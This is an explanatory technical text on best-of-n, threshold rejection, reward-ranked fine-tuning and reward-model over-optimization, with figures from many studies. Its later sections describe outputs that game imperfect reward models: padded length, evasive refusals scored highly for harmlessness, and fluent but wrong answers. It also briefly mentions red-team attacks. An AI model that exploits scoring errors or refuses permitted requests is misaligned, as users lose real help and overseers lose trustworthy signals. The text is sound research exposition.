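Threshold rejection sets a minimum score and discards every response below it. To get one response per prompt, a system keeps drawing until one passes. If a fraction a of the policy's responses pass, this takes 1/a draws on average. Every passing response becomes 1/a times as likely, and the others become impossible. The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the passing responses, which is ln(1/a) because the multiplier is the same for all of them.

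Keeping the top sixteenth costs 16 draws on average, the same as best-of-16, but selects harder:

| | Best-of-16 | Keeping the top sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 16 | 16 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| Average percentile of the result | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Chance that the result is below the top sixteenth | 36% | 0% |
| Chance of needing more than 48 draws | 0% | 4.5% |

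Best-of-16 has to return a response even when all 16 are mediocre, while a threshold lets the system keep sampling. Threshold rejection therefore achieves a higher average rank for the same average number of draws, though the number of draws is unpredictable. It also moves the policy further than best-of-n does for the same rank. Best-of-n needs about 42 samples to match the threshold's divergence of 2.77 nats, and its average percentile is then 97.7, which is higher than the threshold's.

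These figures assume that the developer knows which score cuts off the top sixteenth for each prompt. Developers usually set one threshold for all prompts, although Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across prompts. With the threshold of 1.5 from the earlier example, the system would keep drawing egg answers forever and accept the first tax answer. The fraction a is 0 for the egg prompt and 1 for the tax prompt, so the rule doesn't select among the responses to either.

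Thresholds also don't carry over from one reward model to another. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models, with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, on the same preference data. They subtracted 4.82 from the smaller model's scores and 14.4 from the larger one's to bring the starting policy's average score close to zero. A threshold of 10 on the raw scores would have rejected a response with an average score under the smaller model but accepted one under the larger model.

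Even when scores have a meaningful scale, a fixed threshold removes more responses to hard prompts than to easy ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a filter that kept only coding responses that earlier versions of Llama 3 rated as passing on both correctness and style. Training on the filtered responses at first made the model worse on benchmarks, because the filter had mostly removed examples with difficult prompts. Revising responses to the hardest prompts until they passed fixed this.

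Still, scores from a ranking loss can be roughly comparable across prompts. The Llama 2 team had three people rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward models' scores matched the ratings well overall. The team also converted the safety score to a range from 0 to 1 and set a threshold of 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55 percent of all unsafe responses fell below it. During reinforcement learning, a response below the threshold received its safety score as the reward, even if the prompt had nothing to do with safety. Other responses to such prompts received their helpfulness score.

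### Declining to answer

GopherCite combines best-of-n selection with rejection of low scores. It draws up to 64 answers to a question, takes the one with the highest score, and replaces it with "I don't know" if that score is below a fixed threshold, the same for every question.

Declining to answer about 30 percent of the questions raised the share of good answers among the rest from 80 to 90 percent on factual questions, and from 67 to 80 percent on questions that call for an explanation. Human-written reference answers to the factual questions passed the same checks 83.5 percent of the time, but the humans had to answer every question. Choosing which questions to decline by the reward model's score also worked better than choosing by the probability that the policy assigned to its own answer.

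The threshold also rejects many good answers. If 80 percent of answers to factual questions are good, and GopherCite attempts 70 percent of the questions and answers 90 percent of those well, then about 57 percent of the answers it withholds would have been good ((0.80 − 0.70 × 0.90) / 0.30 ≈ 0.57). For explanations the figure is about 37 percent. Whether that's acceptable depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer.

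One threshold for all questions worked here even though the reward model learned mainly from comparisons between responses to the same question. It may have helped that every response had the same form, an answer and a supporting quote. The reward model was also trained to predict whether an individual response was both plausible and supported. Such absolute labels can give scores a common zero across questions. Menick and colleagues didn't test how much this training contributed to the threshold's success.

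The threshold should depend on the number of samples. If a single answer passes 2 percent of the time, the best of 64 passes 73 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). A developer who increases n to improve the answers will also make the system decline less often, unless they raise the threshold.

A high score from a reward model indicates only the qualities that its training labels measured. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59 percent of GopherCite's answers to be plausible and supported, but only 22 percent to be truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters accepted the quote as support, so a reward model trained on judgments like theirs is unlikely to give that answer a low score.

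### What "rejection sampling" means

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a target distribution that is hard to sample directly. The user draws a candidate from an easier distribution and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much more likely it is under the target distribution than under the easier one. The accepted candidates follow the target distribution exactly.

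In work on language models, "rejection sampling" usually means best-of-n. *WebGPT* uses it that way, and OpenAI's post lists "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for best-of-n. *Llama 2* also uses it for a training method in which the policy learns from the responses that best-of-n selected. Threshold rejection is closer to the statistical meaning. It accepts each candidate with probability 1 or 0 depending on its score, so the accepted responses follow exactly the policy's distribution restricted to high scores. In best-of-n, whether a response is kept also depends on the other n − 1.

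### Training on the selected responses

Best-of-n generates n responses for every prompt. A developer can instead run it once on a large set of prompts and fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, so that a single response comes closer to what best-of-n would have picked. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes this as a way to use a reward model without the instability of reinforcement learning. Lambert calls this fine-tuning method one of the most widely used and least documented in the field, with no standard implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well.

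RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is a simple version. Dong and colleagues repeat three steps until the average score stops rising:

1. Take 2,048 prompts and draw K responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score the responses and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the 2,048 winners, in the same way as on human-written examples.

RAFT compares only responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts don't need a common zero. If it instead kept the responses with the 2,048 highest scores overall, differences in the zero point between prompts would affect the selection, and the policy might end up training mostly on tax questions.

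Before RAFT, the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had an average score of 0.77. After RAFT, the average was 2.18 with K = 8 samples, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32, so quadrupling the number of samples added just 0.15. Training time rose only from 5 hours with K = 8 to 7 with K = 32, because the policy needed fewer rounds with the better examples.

Fine-tuning captured only part of the benefit of selection. The best of 8 responses from the starting policy averaged 2.91, while a single response from the policy trained with K = 8 averaged 2.18. By this measure, 15 to 18 rounds of training closed about two-thirds of the gap between the starting policy's single-response and best-of-8 scores. The trained policy needs only an eighth as much computation per answer. A developer can also apply best-of-n to the trained policy, and in RAFT's training runs the best-of-8 score kept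 rising along with the single-response score.

RAFT also did better than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task. On 100 prompts, people preferred RAFT's response to that of one PPO policy 66 times and the PPO response 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a second PPO policy with a weaker KL penalty, RAFT won 44 to 32, with 24 ties. The setup favored RAFT, because memory limits forced the team to train PPO with LoRA while RAFT updated all the weights.

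Meta used this method for most of Llama 2's training with human feedback. The first four versions used only fine-tuning on selected responses, and Meta added PPO after that. For each prompt, the most recent model generated K responses, and the one that the best available reward model scored highest became the new fine-tuning target.

Training on only the latest version's best responses caused some forgetting. The third version was generally better than the second but worse at writing rhyming poetry. The team then mixed in top responses from all earlier versions and reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem. A likely cause is that each round's training data contained only the latest model's responses to the chosen prompts. If few of those prompts asked for poems, the data would do little to preserve that skill.

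*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that drawing new samples from the updated model each round was far more sample-efficient than always drawing them from the original model. Each round fine-tuned the model on 2,048 outputs, each the highest-scoring of 32 samples.

A model can also be trained on responses selected from another model. Meta ran the selection only with its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained the smaller models on the results. Dong and colleagues tested the same idea with a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose responses initially averaged a score of −1.23. Training on its own best responses raised the average to 0.21, and training on the best responses from the 7-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.74.

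The Llama 3 team kept the method, typically with 10 to 30 responses per prompt. For languages other than English, the team first filtered out responses in the wrong language or script, such as a reply in Devanagari to a question in romanized Hindi, then used the reward model to choose among the rest. In early rounds the team varied the temperature between 0.2 and 1, but high temperatures sometimes made the model switch languages partway through a response, so the team used 0.6 in the last round. Responses selected this way made up about 19 percent of the multilingual training data.

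Selection helps only if it adds information the policy lacks. Llama 3's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from training on its own code and sometimes got worse. To make this data useful, the team ran the code through automatic checks and tests, let the model fix its mistakes, and kept only the examples that passed. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. A reward model provides the same kind of outside signal for tasks without tests, but with less certainty.

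### Accepting lower scores some of the time

Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring response, which makes sense only if small differences in score can be trusted. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) returns to textbook rejection sampling as a less extreme alternative.

Their target is the policy that gives the best balance between a high average score and a small KL divergence from the starting policy. For a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, this policy has a known form:

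π*(y) = π(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π is the starting policy and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over all possible responses. The textbook rule accepts a candidate with probability π*(y) / (M · π(y)), where M is the largest value of π*/π. Both π and Z cancel, which leaves

P(accept y) = e^((r(y) − r_max)/β).

Here r_max is the highest score among the candidates that haven't been accepted yet. In theory it should be the highest score of any possible response, so the method is exact only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect acceptance, so this rule doesn't need a common zero across prompts either.

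For the egg answers, which scored 1.2 and 0.4, r_max is 1.2 and the six-minute answer always passes. With β = 0.5, the vague answer passes 20 percent of the time (e^−1.6). With β = 5 it passes 85 percent of the time, so selection has little effect, and with β = 0.05 it almost never passes. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring answer survives and the rule becomes best-of-n. A lower β therefore reflects more trust in the reward model. Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summarization, and 0.5 gave the best results.

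They drew 64 responses per prompt, accepted 8 with this rule and had a reward model compare them in pairs. They then trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these pairs instead of training it to imitate a single best response. The table gives the percentage of responses that an AI judge preferred to the reference text. The policies in all but the first two rows were trained with the direct preference optimization loss.

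| Training data | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Best response only (one round of RAFT) | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| All responses above a threshold | 34.4 | 15.6 |
| The original human preference pairs | 67.7 | 24.0 |
| New pairs, drawn directly from the starting policy | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| New pairs, accepted with the statistical rule | 71.9 | 41.0 |

The threshold method rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and kept every response that scored above 0.7. It did much worse than keeping only the best. One reason may be that it trained on many middling responses along with the good ones. However, it was designed to run for several rounds with rising thresholds, and here both it and RAFT ran for only one round.

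The acceptance rule itself added only 1.4 to 2.9 points in this test. On dialogue, most of the improvement came from training the policy on pairs of its own responses, labeled by the reward model. Human raters saw a bigger difference from the rule. When choosing the best of three summaries, they picked the one from the policy trained with the acceptance rule 48 percent of the time and the one from the policy trained on directly drawn pairs 10 percent of the time. For dialogue, the figures were 31 and 22 percent.

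## 2020–2026: how selecting for a high score makes outputs worse

Best-of-n, threshold rejection and training on selected responses all rely on higher-scoring responses being better. This is usually true of ordinary responses, but a very high score can also come from a reward model error, and stronger selection picks more of the responses that the model has overrated. Over-optimization is when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once it is used as a target.

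### The first curves

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization made the summaries better. As optimization continued, labelers liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the scores were anti-correlated with human preference. One of these policies had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 for the team's final policy.

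They also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, using three reward models and ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate examples. On the better summaries from policies trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed 62 percent of the time.

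### A gold model in place of people

Tracing these curves precisely takes far more human judgments than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a reward model:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They called it the gold model.
2. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
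3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores along the way.

The gold score rose and then fell, and its path followed a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold score is

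R(d) = d · (α − β · d),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d).

Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score, with the starting policy's average set to zero. Both α and β depend on the proxy and the method, so a β from one formula can't be used in the other. Roughly, α measures how much the first bit of optimization helps, and β measures how quickly that benefit shrinks. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

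Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new results matched the formula's predictions.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts are much messier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer the proxy scored highest was a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it was one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model's scores are imperfect too. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the gold model that labeled its data, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

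### Finding the peak

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

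| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 147 takes nine times as much computation and raises the gold score by 0.08, and increasing it to 1,000 loses about half of that gain. In this example, the gold score wouldn't return to zero until d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples.

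Raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the peak from 147 samples to about 15, where its height is 0.53. A developer who tuned n for one reward model and then switched to a worse one could easily end up well past the peak.

### How model size and data move the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so the gold score peaked later and higher. β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, which makes it possible to predict the peak for a proxy of a new size.

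More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of how much model size or the amount of data contributed to that loss. They found weak evidence for this. A head on a small frozen backbone often ranks held-out pairs less accurately than a fully trained model does, and adding data soon stops helping. If they are right, output quality should peak at a smaller n with such a head than with a fully trained model. This is a guess, because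 the experiments didn't compare frozen and trained backbones.

Over-optimization was no worse with a 6-billion-parameter policy than with a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. At 6 nats from the initial policy, best-of-n may therefore be past its peak while reinforcement learning is still far short of its own. When the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from the two methods about equally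 good at the same average proxy score.

A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings used. Later remedies included combining several reward models and selecting less strictly.

### Random errors cause a shortfall, not a fall

It may seem obvious that an imperfect score would eventually mislead, but ordinary random error isn't enough to make quality fall. Suppose that

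score = true quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so its score is about 2.5 above the average score.

Half of the variation in scores comes from quality and half from error, so only half of that gain, about 1.25, is a rise in true quality. The rest is error. With 64 samples the score gain is 3.3 and the true gain is 1.7, and with 512 they are 4.3 and 2.2. The true gain is half the score gain at every n, but more samples always help.

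Independent errors also can't make the winner worse on average than an unselected response. For any given error, a better response gets a higher score and so has a higher chance of winning. Selection therefore favors better responses at least slightly, whatever the distribution of the errors.

Quality can fall from its peak if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the score equals true quality exactly, except that one response in 100 triggers a glitch that adds 10 points. With 16 samples, 85 percent of batches contain no glitch, and the winner's average quality is about 1.5. With 200 samples, 87 percent of batches contain at least one glitch, a glitched response wins in each of those batches, and the average falls to about 0.8. It stays above zero because some batches contain several glitched responses, and the best of those wins. If the glitches also varied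 enormously in size, the response with the largest glitch would win almost regardless of its quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this for threshold rejection. They call an error distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a much lighter tail, then the average quality of the accepted responses returns to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

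They also showed that a KL penalty is unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce a response with an enormous score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stayed close to zero and its responses were no better than before. Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it can only choose among responses sampled from the policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad family of score distributions, the average score of the selected response grows at most like a power of ln n. But this bound applies only to the proxy score, and true quality can still fall.

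### Errors that depend on quality

Real reward models may not produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on 16,000 responses written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and on tens of thousands of strings of random tokens. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was only about 1.9 points above a typical response, and the Llama model would essentially never write it.

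This is a puzzle, since OpenAI's experiments had found a clear fall. The likeliest explanation, according to Kwa and colleagues, is that errors aren't independent of quality. (They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would find more extreme scores.)

They give an example in which selection by score goes wrong only because the error depends on quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre responses, those with a quality between −1 and 1, get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored accurately. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and neither quality nor error has a heavy tail. Yet a response with a score of 6 is almost certainly mediocre, because a quality of 6 or more occurs about once in a billion responses, whereas a mediocre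 response gets an error above 5 about once in 160. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average quality of the responses that pass from about 0.74 to 0.34, and no threshold brings it above 1.

In that example the errors are largest for middling responses, so middling responses win. If they are largest for bad responses, selection can do worse than picking at random. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens in each case when quality has an upper and a lower limit:

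| Errors | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all responses | Keeps rising toward the best possible |
| Laplace, with tails that shrink exponentially | Rises and levels off above the unselected average |
| Heavy-tailed | Can rise, but ends at the unselected average |
| Normal, with the widest spread for bad responses | Can end below the unselected average |

So a fall in quality requires heavy-tailed errors, or something like them, only when the errors are independent of quality. In simulations with n up to 512, quality in the worst case of the last kind fell 1.9 standard deviations from its peak and ended below that of random selection. In one of the failing cases, the score still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

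For problems with right and wrong answers, the same argument becomes a contest between two groups. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) point out that best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups' scores are normal, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones are more spread out, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

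n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, n* depends heavily on the standard deviation of the incorrect answers' scores. If that is 1.2, n* is about 270,000, so the problem would probably go unnoticed. At 1.3, n* is about 260, and at 1.5 it is about 7. The formula is only a rough guide, especially for small n, but it explains why two reward models that look similar on ordinary responses can behave differently under selection.

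Yano and colleagues then used six leading reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of math and coding problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, a combination that leads accuracy to fall as n grows. Accuracy did fall in some cases, most often with a reward model called RAMO.

A reward model could well be less consistent on bad responses, because there are many more ways for an answer to be wrong than right, and some wrong answers look very convincing. Gao and colleagues explain their own curves in a related way. As selection gets heavier, the winning responses are increasingly out-of-distribution, so patterns that held in the training data stop holding. They attribute most of β to this, and they attribute the ordinary shortfall from random error to a lower α.

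### What over-optimized outputs look like

Length is the best-documented problem. A reward model that has learned to favor longer answers will keep favoring them past the point where extra words help. In other experiments in the same setting, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Padding is hard to measure because extra length sometimes improves an output. Stiennon and colleagues limited their Reddit summaries to 48 tokens, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries within that limit. Correcting for length lowered the share of people who preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, though the corrected share was still about 65 percent for the larger policy. The extra length was partly useful because the longer summaries covered more of the original post.

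Evasive refusals are another risk, particularly if the reward model scores harmlessness. "I can't help with that" is almost never harmful, so a reward model that gives too little weight to helpfulness will score it highly. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) tested rejection sampling as a defense against people trying to provoke harmful answers. The defense didn't get stronger as the language model grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, whereas models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew.

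Whether selection leads to more refusals depends on the reward model. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, found that best-of-64 with a recent version of Skywork and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lowered the share of harmless prompts refused from 6.0 to 0.4 percent. It also cut the success rate of attacks from 54 to 34 percent. However, they counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of a response, so a vague answer without those phrases would have counted as a real one.

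Selection also reduces variety, even when the reward model is right. In the earlier egg example, the policy gave its three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, so two people asking the same question would get the same answer 38 percent of the time. With best-of-4 that rises to 47 percent, and with best-of-16 to 95 percent. This may not matter when a question has one good answer, but it's a bigger loss if the prompt asks for a poem or a name for a cat. Real policies have far more possible answers, but with 64 samples, half of the winners come from the highest-scoring 1.1 percent of responses. If the reward model gives one style higher scores, most of those responses will be written in it.

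Answers that are wrong but well written are the hardest failures to spot because, unlike padding or a refusal, they can't be recognized without checking the answer. Lin and Zhang note that a reward model may give a high score to reasoning that reads smoothly but contains a logical error.

### Accuracy falls while the score rises

Multiple-choice questions make that check easy. Lin and Zhang used MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, with the same policy and reward model as above. As they raised n from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then fell, while the average score of the selected answers kept rising. Skywork was among the best reward models on a standard benchmark at the time, so a weak reward model doesn't explain the result.

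But this drop in accuracy erased only part of the gain from selection. In the main tests, the policy answered 44.1 percent of questions correctly with a single response and 52.5 percent with best-of-64. On an easier science exam, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 92.8 percent. A developer who used 64 samples instead of the ideal number would have wasted some computation and lost a little accuracy, but would still have done much better than with no selection.

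The main MMLU-Pro test also had only 210 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Lin and Zhang compared best-of-n with their own method, which uses the reward model to steer the text as the policy writes it. Their method's accuracy kept rising with more computation, and it scored 54.0 percent in the main test, just 1.5 points above best-of-64.

### Does it matter at the n people use?

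One could argue that over-optimization is mostly a problem when n is much larger than the 4 to 64 responses many developers draw. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers were clearly better than single ones, and OpenAI used up to 60,000 samples to trace its curves.

Gui and colleagues provide the broadest support for the reply. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, including MMLU-Pro, using 32 responses per prompt from four policies. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. None of the six combinations where it was less accurate involved MMLU-Pro. This suggests that a serious failure on that exam isn't typical, but it doesn't contradict Lin and Zhang, who used a different policy and up to 48 samples, and whose selected answers also stayed well above the unselected average.

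All six failures were in code generation. With one reward model, Eurus, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by n = 32. With three others, best-of-n was worse than a single response from the start; accuracy fell by 16.5 points with Starling, 17.1 with InternLM2 and 7.6 with Nemotron. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so even a very large reward model can fail this way. Choosing n on separate data raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, but by less than 1 point across all 65.

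In a second experiment, the team drew 256 answers to each problem in two sets of math problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy did not clearly fall in any case. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers to the harder problems, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower by n = 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format caused no clear fall, so the unfamiliar format may have done as much harm as the missing question. Selecting by a reward model's scores can therefore start to reduce accuracy at a small n if a developer gives the model text in an unfamiliar form, even if it causes no clear fall with the usual input.

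The reply is therefore right about the average case but unreliable for any particular one. The loss depends on the policy, reward model and task, so a developer has to measure it for each combination. A test with small n also can't establish that a larger n is safe. If the reward model badly overrates one response in 1,000 and scores it above all the others, best-of-32 returns such a response about 3 percent of the time, which a small test could easily miss. Best-of-1,000 returns one 63 percent of the time.

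Repeated training on selected responses can also have the effect of a much larger n. If a policy learned to reproduce its best-of-32 responses perfectly, applying best-of-32 to the new policy would be equivalent to applying best-of-1,024 to the original, because the winner of 32 winners is the best of all 1,024 draws. A third round would make it best-of-32,768. Real fine-tuning captures only part of each round's gain, and fresh human labels between rounds can correct some of the reward model's mistakes. But a team that runs ten or more rounds against the same reward model, as RAFT did, is selecting much harder than its n suggests.

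## 2023–2026: estimating how far a score can be trusted

A reward model returns a score with no indication of how reliable it is. With a measure of uncertainty for each response, a developer could mark down the doubtful ones:

adjusted score = score − k · uncertainty,

where k is a number the developer chooses. The adjustment can change the winner of best-of-n only if some candidates are more uncertain than others, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged.

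The relevant uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, not from disagreement among labelers. If people are evenly split between two answers, a prediction of 50 percent is correct, and more labels won't change it. A reward model may also predict 50 percent because both answers are unlike anything in its training data, in which case more labels could change the prediction a lot.

### Comparing several reward models

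One way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of the same pretrained model on the same preference pairs. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the data. To combine the five scores for a response, the team tried the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

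adjusted score = mean(r₁, …, r₅) − k · variance(r₁, …, r₅).

Suppose five models score an accurate answer and a wrong answer to the egg question, and one model badly overrates the wrong answer.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Ranking by the mean score selects the wrong answer, but the other two rules do not. Using the lowest score protects against any error that at least one model avoids.

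Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setup like OpenAI's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models and clean labels, all three rules ended with a gold score about 30 percent higher than the average single model's. When they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the gain was about 75 percent. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimization in either case, but with noisy labels, selecting by the plain mean eventually gave worse responses.

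These gains are for n = 12,500, where a single reward model can be well past its peak, so they are little evidence of the gains at best-of-16. Percentage gains in a reward score also depend on where its zero is. Still, the benefit remained with larger reward models or more data, and four models worked about as well as five.

The lowest-score rule has a weakness that Coste's results don't reveal. The Bradley–Terry loss allows each model to add its own constant to every score for a prompt. If one of the five models scores all egg answers 3 points lower than the others do, its score will nearly always be the lowest, and the other four scores will rarely affect the choice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum in each training pair, which pulls every model's scores toward the same center. The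 mean doesn't have this problem in best-of-n, since the constants add the same amount to every candidate.

### Models with the same backbone make the same mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues studied whether reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model differ enough for comparing their scores to reveal errors. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models per size had almost identical accuracy on held-out pairs.

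The differences between reward models appeared when their scores were used to select outputs. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter reward models gave a single summary an average score of 0.67 and their own best-of-64 picks 2.88. Other reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained backbone gave those picks 2.63, and reward models with a different backbone gave them 2.35. Checking the picks with models that shared a backbone therefore revealed less than half of the apparent overrating.

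The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected response above a single response from the starting policy. Both ensembles average five scores.

| Scorer | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretrained backbone | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretrained backbones | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. Both ensembles also did better than the single model when a separate language model acted as judge. With this judge, different backbones had a clear advantage on summaries but no significant one on dialogue.

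In these tests the mean usually did as well as any other rule, whereas Coste and colleagues had found it the riskiest. The most likely reason is that 64 samples seldom include the extreme errors found among 12,500, although the two teams also used different data.

Even reward models with different backbones can share errors that an ensemble doesn't correct. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, about half of the dialogue policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so a penalty on disagreement couldn't prevent them. Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when a comparison is close, but far from the training data every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

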